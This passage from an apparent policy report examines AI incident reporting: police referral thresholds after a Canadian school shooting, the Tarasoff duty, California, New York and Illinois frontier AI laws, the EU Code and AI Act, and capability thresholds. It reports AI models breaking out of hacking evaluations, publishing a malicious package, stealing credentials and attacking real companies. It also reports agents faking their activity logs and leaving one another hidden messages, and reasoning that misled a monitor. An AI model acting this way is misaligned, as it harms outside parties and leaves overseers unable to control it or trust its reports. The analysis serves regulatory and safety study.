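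O'Leary wrote that work on the new criteria had begun "several months ago", which was before the attack. OpenAI may therefore have replaced its old standard with a looser one while an account it had already banned met the new one. In March the company told the Canadian government that it would re-examine past cases under the new protocol. Any company that lowers its referral threshold should do the same, since it already has the flagged conversations on file and doesn't have to scan anyone new.

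OpenAI also promised Canada a direct point of contact for the police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

### Three possible standards

A law could set the referral threshold at several levels. The strictest would require a threat to be imminent and credible. A middle standard would cover any serious and credible threat, imminent or not. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, favours something like this. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), she argued that the police should hear about real concerns for people's safety "even if it's not imminent". The loosest standard would require only reasonable grounds to suspect a risk.

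| Standard | What the company must conclude | Similar wording | The June 2025 account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent and credible | The user may really attack someone, and soon | OpenAI's policy | Not referred in 2025; OpenAI would refer it now |
| Serious and credible | The user may really attack someone, at some point | Laidlaw's suggestion | Probably referred |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | Specific facts make an attack a real possibility | Section 58 of Canada's Bill C-34 | Almost certainly referred |

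Under the strictest standard, the reviewers' decision was defensible if they had seen only general fantasies and scenarios of gun violence. The user had given no date and, in the spring exchange, no specific target. But reviewers can seldom tell from a chat log when someone will act unless the person says so, so a user who plans an attack on paper or with a friend will look less dangerous than one who asks a chatbot for help with the schedule.

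Under the middle standard, the decision depends on whether she meant what she wrote. She had rejected ChatGPT's suggestion that her thoughts were harmless, and OpenAI considered the account dangerous enough to ban. But "I just haven't" is not a statement of intent, and some people write disturbing things to a chatbot for the thrill of it. A referral seems the better answer, particularly if OpenAI's investigators recommended one, but careful reviewers could disagree.

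The loosest standard is reasonable suspicion, which in Canadian law requires a possibility based on objective facts, whereas reasonable belief requires a probability. An account banned for repeated scenarios of gun violence would probably meet the suspicion standard, but so would many accounts whose owners will never hurt anyone. Applying it could lead OpenAI to refer a large share of its bans for violence to the police, and its published policy doesn't give the number of such bans.

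### What privacy law allows

Privacy law permits referrals in emergencies, and its wording resembles the strictest standard. The main American statute, the Stored Communications Act, generally prohibits providers of electronic communication services from giving customers' data to the government. As Van Dort explains, it makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury "requires disclosure without delay". Canada's private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, also allows disclosure in an emergency but doesn't require it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation permits the use of personal data when necessary to protect someone's life.

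The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and requires hosting services to make such reports, but it isn't settled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

Because of the phrase "without delay," an American company that reported a threat that wasn't imminent, such as a user who might attack someone next year, could fall outside the exception. If Congress adopted the middle standard, it would also have to widen the exception. Otherwise, one law would require companies to disclose these threats and another would arguably prohibit it.

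The act may not cover chatbots. OpenAI cited it to try to keep the shooter's conversations sealed, but on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Her order concerned only the sealing of court documents, so another court could reach a different conclusion.

### Canada's choice in section 58

Section 58 of Canada's Bill C-34 would require each chatbot operator to submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. Like a social media service, the operator would have to describe its "criteria and processes, if any" for deciding when to notify the RCMP or another police force, but the bill would not require it to notify them.

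The section covers content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect "a risk" that someone will commit an act that would kill or seriously injure another person. This standard is even lower than reasonable grounds to suspect that the person will commit the act, but the bill uses it only to define what the operator must describe.

The text from the House of Commons of Canada would require an operator that notifies the police to report the number of notifications, the agencies it contacted and the circumstances of each case. The published version of the plan must leave out the circumstances and anything else about a notification that could prejudice a criminal investigation.

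The required figures also would not have shown the decision that caused the controversy, because the bill counts only the notifications a company makes. If section 58 had been in force in 2025, OpenAI's count would have been the same whether its staff had argued for days about the Tumbler Ridge account or had never seen it. A more useful rule would also require companies to report the number of cases that reviewers escalated for possible referral but the company decided not to refer. The Commission could examine a sample of those files to see whether the company follows its own criteria.

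This contrasts oddly with section 51, because an operator whose chatbot had just ended a conversation about killing someone could still decide to tell nobody.

British Columbia had asked for more than the online safety bill provides. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general at the time, welcomed the bill but objected that it doesn't require AI companies to report violent content to the police. She said the federal culture minister, Marc Miller, had told her the government wants guidelines on platforms' responsibility to report certain content (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

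### Should referral be a legal duty?

The province and the victims object to leaving the decision with the company. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province's suit alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. The argument for a legal duty to report doesn't depend on that allegation being true. Every referral can reduce users' trust in a company, while a decision not to refer doesn't hurt the company unless someone is harmed and the decision becomes public. With a legal duty, the company would also have to consider the penalty for not reporting.

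A duty would also make the treatment of threats more consistent. Laidlaw notes that every AI company sets its own policy on when to inform the police, so the same words could lead to a police visit on one service and only a ban on another. Two weeks after the attack, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold.

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, British Columbia law professor Robert Diab argues against a duty to report. He accepts that doctors must report suspected child abuse and that banks must report suspicious transactions, but he thinks an AI company is in a different position because it has to predict what a person will do from what the person types. Professionals who assess threats also consider psychiatric history, criminal record and access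 to weapons. The company has only fragments of conversation, and people often use chatbots to write crime novels, role-play and vent.

He expects that companies under a duty would report too much to protect themselves. The police would then have to sort through the referrals, and users would stop discussing difficult feelings with chatbots. He considers a compromise in which an independent agency screens reports before the police see them, much as Canada's financial intelligence agency does with reports from banks. He thinks this would reduce over-reporting, but that the agency would still depend on companies scanning private conversations and would still have to judge fragments of them. He prefers voluntary standards that governments negotiate with the companies.

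Diab's account of the case partly weakens his argument about context. The police had made several mental-health calls to the shooter's home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Officers had also seized firearms from the household, which their lawful owner then petitioned to get back. OpenAI probably knew little or none of this history. A referral in June 2025 would have given her messages to the police, who knew it. Nobody can say whether they would have acted differently, but a company's lack of context is a reason to refer a worrying case as well as a reason for caution.

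His objection about volume is harder to answer, because real attackers are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber them. Laidlaw shares this concern and called a duty to report every possible suspicion "just not workable", because the police couldn't handle the reports and companies would report a lot of harmless behaviour. She recalled that the federal government considered a reporting requirement in 2021 and dropped it after strong opposition. She also thinks a legal baseline might not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had.

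Van Dort proposes a tipline modelled on the one for child sexual abuse material. Companies would report serious threats their systems flagged, and experts would decide which ones to pass on. This could reduce unnecessary police visits. She concedes that it might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent.

A narrower duty to report could apply only after a company's trained reviewers had concluded that a threat was serious and credible. It would cover cases in which executives overrule investigators who recommend a referral, but it would not require a report for every automated flag. However, a company could avoid the duty by reviewing fewer accounts. A legislature could prevent this by also requiring companies to look for threats, but compelled scanning raises constitutional questions.

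### The Tarasoff rule in court

Without a statute, the plaintiffs have to persuade a court that OpenAI had a duty of care. The closest precedent concerns psychotherapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

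In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist can have a duty to protect a patient's intended victim. The duty arises when the therapist determines, or should have determined by the standards of the profession, that the patient presents a serious danger of violence. The therapist must then take reasonable care, which may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. American law doesn't generally require people to control someone else's conduct or warn others about it, but the court based an exception on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

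California later narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a boy who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. The state legislature then limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. Most other states adopted some version of the duty, and researchers have since studied whether these laws changed homicide rates.

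OpenAI denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. OpenAI is making a similar argument in a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also says in that case that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned.

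The comparison with a therapist is partly apt. People confide in chatbots about their mental health, and Corley noted that this user had said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. OpenAI also employs people to judge whether users are dangerous, and it consults mental health experts on hard cases. But it never accepted her as a patient. No profession has agreed standards for judging from a chat log whether someone is dangerous, so a court would have little to measure the reviewers' decisions against.

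Even if a court accepted the comparison, the plaintiffs would have to show that someone could have identified the victims. OpenAI stated in its motion that more than 10,000 of the messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff, as EconoTimes reported. A threat against West Edmonton Mall names a place, but the mall is in another province, and none of the victims was attacked there. The usual *Tarasoff* rule would therefore fit this case poorly. To win on this point, the plaintiffs probably need a broader duty to notify the police when a user threatens the public at large.

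The plaintiffs' other claims, including that OpenAI aided and abetted the attack, don't depend on a duty to warn. They allege, for example, that ChatGPT advised the shooter to present violent prompts as fiction to get around its safeguards. OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote selectively. By its count, ChatGPT gave her over 1,800 refusals and suggested professional help on more than 500 occasions. These numbers help to rebut the claim that the chatbot simply encouraged her. They help OpenAI less on the question of warning, because a company can count refusals, and 1,800 for one person is itself a warning sign if many of them concerned violence.

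OpenAI has also argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. In September, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company had filed dozens of motions on that ground, pointing out that the witnesses and records are there and that the shooting involves local policing, mental-health care and gun regulation. *Tarasoff* would not bind a Canadian court. The hearing on the motion to dismiss is set for February 11, 2027.

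### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company released this figure on October 30 without giving the number of users or conversations behind the referrals, the countries or agencies that received them, or a total for any earlier quarter. OpenAI also didn't say how many referrals concerned a specific person or how many led to arrests or charges.

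Without these details, the figure could mean that OpenAI is careful or that it misses most of the dangerous cases. Arrests alone wouldn't show which, because the police may arrest a harmless person or find no grounds to arrest a dangerous one. It would help to know how many cases reviewers escalated, how many they referred, and what the police concluded about each. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to publishing any of these numbers.

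OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support. In one, a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo was accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His custody began around June 20, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter that the figure covers.

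If the reported accusation is true, the case for a referral was stronger than at Tumbler Ridge because there was an identifiable victim, a child whom the man could presumably reach at any time. A reviewer who waited for him to name a date would have risked serious harm to the child.

His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is correct, it is a serious flaw in the referral. Prosecutors and defence lawyers would both need the replies, which might show that he was writing a story with the chatbot, that the chatbot had introduced the idea of violence, or that he had kept returning to his plan after it tried to talk him out of it. A law on referrals could require companies to preserve the whole conversation and hand over both sides of the relevant part, so that investigators can check the company's interpretation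 before they detain anyone.

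## What must developers watch for in the model itself?

The duties to detect a suicidal user or a planned attack concern what people write to a chatbot. Frontier developers also have to watch their own models. Laws in three US states list events that a developer must report to the government. The same laws require the largest developers to decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection.

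### Four reportable events in California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

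- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what a model produces.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

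The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count towards the $1 billion.

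These thresholds are very uneven. A developer must report a loss of control that breaks one person's arm, but must report an autonomous cyberattack that hurts nobody only if it causes more than $1 billion in losses. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the provision on weights wouldn't require a report until someone was hurt. The law also doesn't define "loss of control."

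A separate rule gives developers 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority when a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The rule speeds up some reports, but it doesn't cover dangerous events that fall outside the four definitions of a critical safety incident.

SB 53 does not explicitly require developers to search for incidents. The closest requirement is that large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But the 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so a developer that rarely looks for incidents can report one long after it happened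 and still meet the deadline.

### Shorter deadlines elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* show that the two laws copy California's four definitions almost word for word, including the exception for evaluations. The main difference from California's law is their 72-hour deadline.

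The reporting period can also start sooner in New York and Illinois, where it begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose an engineer finds logs on a Monday suggesting that a model has disabled part of the company's monitoring. In California, the developer could argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until an investigation confirms this, but in New York it would probably have to report by Thursday.

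| Rules | Reportable events | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same four | 72 hours from reasonable belief | January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
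| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | |
| | Someone's death | 10 days | |
| | Serious damage to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days | |

All three states also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. New York's financial regulator, which will receive that state's reports, can write detailed rules under the act. California's law gives its agency no comparable general power, so New York may be the first state to define terms such as "loss of control".

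The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with the EU AI Act. Its incident rules are separate from the act's duties for high-risk systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Meta has not signed it and must show another way that it complies with the act.

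The Code has much lower harm thresholds than the state laws. Signatories must report a single death or a serious cybersecurity breach, and the theft of a model's weights counts even if nobody has used them yet. They must also follow up at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. Each report must describe the chain of events and its root cause, whereas California requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

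### When Claude models broke into real systems

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found four cases that test these definitions well. Each arose in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error in an environment built by an outside partner gave it access, and it attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise.

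Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for the most worrying case, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. The model read that employees of a fictional company would install a certain software package, which didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package within about an hour. One of them leaked a security company's login credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database.

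Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or other production data. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's systems after its own target had shut down. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

SB 53's provision on weights plainly doesn't apply, because nobody took or altered the weights of a Claude model.

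The conduct fits the provision on catastrophic risk, but the damage does not. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the listed causes, and the models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run. But a few hundred database rows and some stolen credentials fall far short of $1 billion in losses, and Anthropic's accounts describe no deaths or injuries.

Whether Anthropic lost control of the models is debatable, because they had left the exercise but were still trying to complete the task they had been given. The answer doesn't affect whether these cases must be reported in California, where a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

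The outcome depended partly on luck. Anthropic believes all fifteen systems belonged to security vendors that deliberately install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If a hospital had installed the package and a patient had been hurt when its equipment failed, the same actions by the model would probably have required a report.

Deception is therefore the only reason a report might have been due. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in any of the cases. However, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said it was dealing with real systems in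 response to about 1% of the evidence. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and found no evidence that the model knew it was misleading anyone.

Some results are less reassuring. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Researchers used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tool's output indicated that it was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool can produce false explanations.

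The reasoning was also misleading in practice. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring programs on the Mythos 5 transcript, the program flagged about 1% of the actions with the model's reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. A human supervisor relying on that program would have been badly misled, regardless of what the model "knew".

Even so, SB 53 probably didn't require a report. It covers deceptive techniques that a model uses "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which suggests the deception must have that aim, and Anthropic found none. Of the four cases, Mythos 5 comes closest to requiring one. Opus 4.7, by contrast, openly wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real company, and attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also concluded that SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic cases.

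The EU Code, by contrast, probably requires a report. Its signatories, including Anthropic, must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. Anthropic has itself called the incidents serious, so at least the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 cases appear to be such breaches.

### What counts as an evaluation

SB 53's exception for safety evaluations applies only to the provision on deception, and only to "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described it too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation in which OpenAI's models got loose in the summer of 2026. A hacking exercise measures whether a model can hack, so the exception shouldn't apply if a model falsifies records to fool its developer during one.

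OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

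Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published an investigation in which they found that the OpenAI agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faked logs look much more like deception against a developer than anything in the Claude cases. The state could still decide that the incident didn't show a materially increased catastrophic risk, but it should revisit the question and explain its answer.

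Investigations of this kind also take longer than the reporting deadlines allow. Anthropic identified its first three cases on July 24. If they had qualified as reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 27 and California's 15-day deadline on August 8. On July 30 the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. By September it had found misalignment in all of them. A developer deciding in early August whether to report would have relied on the first interpretation. SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more, but this doesn't help a developer that decided not to file one.

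The January case shows how long discovery can take. Anthropic missed it in a first review of 141,006 test runs and found it only in August. No reporting deadline began running in the meantime.

### From a test score to a safeguard

All four kinds of critical safety incident involve something that has already gone wrong. For earlier signs, developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger added safeguards. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it defines and assesses these thresholds, but the state doesn't set them. New York has the same requirement, and Illinois will have one from 2028.

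A developer can't directly measure whether a model has crossed a threshold stated in words, such as "can help a novice make a biological weapon". That requires a key risk indicator, a measured quantity that signals a greater risk when it crosses a set value. For biological weapons, this might be the share of laboratory problems that a model solves in a test. Risk managers pair it with a key control indicator, which measures whether a safeguard works. An example is the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks.

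A complete rule connects the two. For example, if a model solves more than 60% of the laboratory problems, the rule might bar its release until the filter blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests in an independent attack test. Without the 99% requirement, a developer could satisfy the rule by installing a filter that hardly works.

Developers also have good reason to act before a model reaches the dangerous score. Testers may fail to bring out everything the model can do, while a determined attacker can spend months on better prompts and tools. The model may also improve between tests. Suppose the danger level really is 60%, testers could underestimate the model by 10 percentage points, and its score could rise by 8 points before the next test. The developer should then act at 42%. This safety margin will unnecessarily restrict some models that score between 42% and 60%. The EU Code requires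 signatories to include a margin that accounts for such uncertainties.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an older example, but it shows each step with real figures. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crossed a threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would then need stronger security for its weights and stronger filters against weapons-related requests.

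In one of Anthropic's tests, participants spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models crossed the threshold. After this result it could not do the same for Opus 4, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, although the test didn't prove that the model had crossed it.

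OpenAI has used the same approach for hacking. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out complete attacks automatically. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for extra safeguards at that capability level.

Requiring the developer to rule out danger reverses the usual burden of proof. It gives the company a reason to design better tests, because a weak test leads to more restrictions. If the developer had to prove that a model was dangerous before adding safeguards, a weak test would work in its favour by finding nothing.

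### More dangerous than what?

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. In Anthropic's test, the group that used only the internet provides the baseline for measuring it. A chatbot that explains how anthrax spreads adds little risk if library books explain the same thing. It may add much more if it can find the mistake in a failed experiment, as an experienced scientist would.

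The choice of baseline can change the result. If developers compare a new model with other companies' models, each release makes the next one look less dangerous, even as the total danger rises. Ten companies could each add a small amount of risk and correctly conclude that their own contribution was minor. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

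SB 53 partly avoids this problem. It excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use this exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions.

The baseline should also reflect how people use a model. A textbook and a chatbot may contain the same facts, but a person can describe a failed experiment to the chatbot and ask what to change. Developers who only check whether each fact appears online would miss most of the added risk.

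### How the published frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos of the French non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process.

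The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies had no good example to copy for much of what the researchers were looking for.

The lack of measurable limits was among the biggest gaps. The companies generally failed to define how much risk is acceptable in numbers (a quantitative risk tolerance), such as a chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 per year that a model contributes to more than 1,000 deaths. They also generally failed to specify the level of ability at which they would pause development. The method scores risk indicators separately on whether they have thresholds in words and whether they have thresholds in numbers, because people are more likely to disagree about what "significantly help" means than about whether 47% is more than 42%.

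These scores measure documents, and a company with a vague framework might still run careful tests. The researchers also chose and weighted the criteria, so the difference between 30% and 35% may mean little. But a low score matters more when a law relies on the document. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, but it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise that contains no number.

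Companies can also change their promises. SB 53 allows a developer to rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A July 2026 KQED article cited a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models approached certain limits.

### Is ability the right thing to measure?

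Critics of capability thresholds argue that what a model can do is a poor proxy for the harm it is likely to cause. The harm also depends on who has access, which safeguards are in place, what the model is connected to and how it tends to behave.

The Claude cases support them. The models got into real systems by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and didn't need to find complex vulnerabilities. If the test environment had been properly sealed, the same abilities would have hurt nobody outside it.

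Behaviour can also vary widely between models with similar abilities. When Anthropic recreated the hacking scenario in simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. A threshold based only on hacking skill would have rated the older model no more dangerous than the newer one, and possibly less.

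Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of trying to get around it. The company released the other version because employees found it more usable and its safety results at the time were only slightly worse. It now considers that decision a mistake.

A more direct approach would be to estimate the probability of harm and set a limit on it. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung found this better in principle, because people ultimately care about harm, but concluded that the estimates weren't yet reliable enough to drive decisions. They recommended using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds.

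An invented example shows the difficulty. If 20 people a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there will be one success every 50 years on average. Nobody knows either number well. If both could be ten times too high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from one success in 5,000 years to two a year. A regulator could hardly enforce a limit based on such an estimate, but it can check whether a model passed a test.

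This is a good reason to keep capability thresholds, but not to measure ability alone. Developers can also test how often a model takes harmful actions, as Anthropic did, though such tests have their own problems. The program that ran Anthropic's simulations was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that caused severe harm had generally concluded, correctly, that the people or systems around them weren't real. The company's pre-release tests had also failed to predict behaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5. A sensible framework would therefore trigger safeguards if a model had either a high score on dangerous abilities or a moderate score combined with frequent reckless actions.

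### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, usually because something else stopped it or by luck. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses to find dangerous conditions before they cause a crash. For AI, a near miss would fall between a dangerous test score, which shows what a model might do, and a critical safety incident, which usually requires someone to have been hurt.

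OpenAI has proposed something close to this. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company wanted to change the law, which it had originally opposed, so that the definition of a serious incident wouldn't depend on injury. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include expanded incident reporting, according to *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (Newsroom America, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, likewise calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

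The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". If a law covered every sign that a model might have reached the internet, the office would receive millions of useless reports. In Anthropic's second review, for example, a first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs such as web addresses. A Claude model then examined those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

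A definition based on what the model did would therefore produce far fewer reports. It could cover any case in which a model gains unauthorized access to a real outside system, escapes an environment meant to contain it, or disables or falsifies the records its developer uses to monitor it. All four Claude cases and the attack on Hugging Face would qualify, without anyone having to decide whether the model intended to deceive.

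Developers might search less carefully for near misses if each one led to a fine or press coverage. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and a near-miss rule could keep that protection and penalise only the failure to report. The rule could also require a short notice within 72 hours and a full analysis after two or three months. In the Mythos 5 case, the state would then have learned about the malicious package in July, and about the biased reasoning once Anthropic had finished studying it.

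## How is a harmful pattern found across many users?

Some harms, such as a model breaking into another company's database, can be investigated as single events. Others are visible only across many cases. A hiring program may reject one well-qualified woman because of a weak answer, a strong field or bad luck. But if it rejects well-qualified women twice as often as equally qualified men, something is probably wrong with the program.

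### The EU's duties after release

The EU AI Act requires companies to look for such patterns in high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, score borrowers or rank emergency calls. Ordinary companion chatbots usually aren't high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider, normally the company that developed the system, to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. The provider uses them to check that the system still meets the act's requirements. The article doesn't specify how large a fall in accuracy, or how many complaints, should trigger further action.

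Article 73 also requires a provider to report serious incidents to the national authorities. A serious incident is a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The report is due as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the text on SpringLex.

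The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that should help authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". Under the draft, a breach of fundamental rights would be reportable only if it significantly interferes with people's rights "on a large scale". Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit score that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. A single unfair rejection would therefore not be reportable, and a provider may never learn of hundreds of similar rejections if it doesn't analyse its data.

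A provider must report a death within ten days, but it must report a serious incident within two days if the incident is also a "widespread infringement", such as the same unlawful practice harming people in three member states at once. Discrimination by a hiring program could qualify. The provider might need months of data to notice the discrimination, and would then have two days to report it.

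The European Commission appears to treat a causal link as likely when the harm would probably not have occurred without the malfunction. This test is a bigger problem for patterns than for single incidents. Suppose software for ranking emergency calls mistakenly gives low priority to 1,000 cardiac arrests, and the delay cuts the patients' chance of survival from 10% to 6%. About 940 of them die, 40 more than would have died without the delay. But any one of the 940 would probably have died anyway, so a provider that applied the test to one death at a time could conclude that it had nothing to report. The test makes more sense if the provider applies it to the total number of deaths.

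### When the duties start

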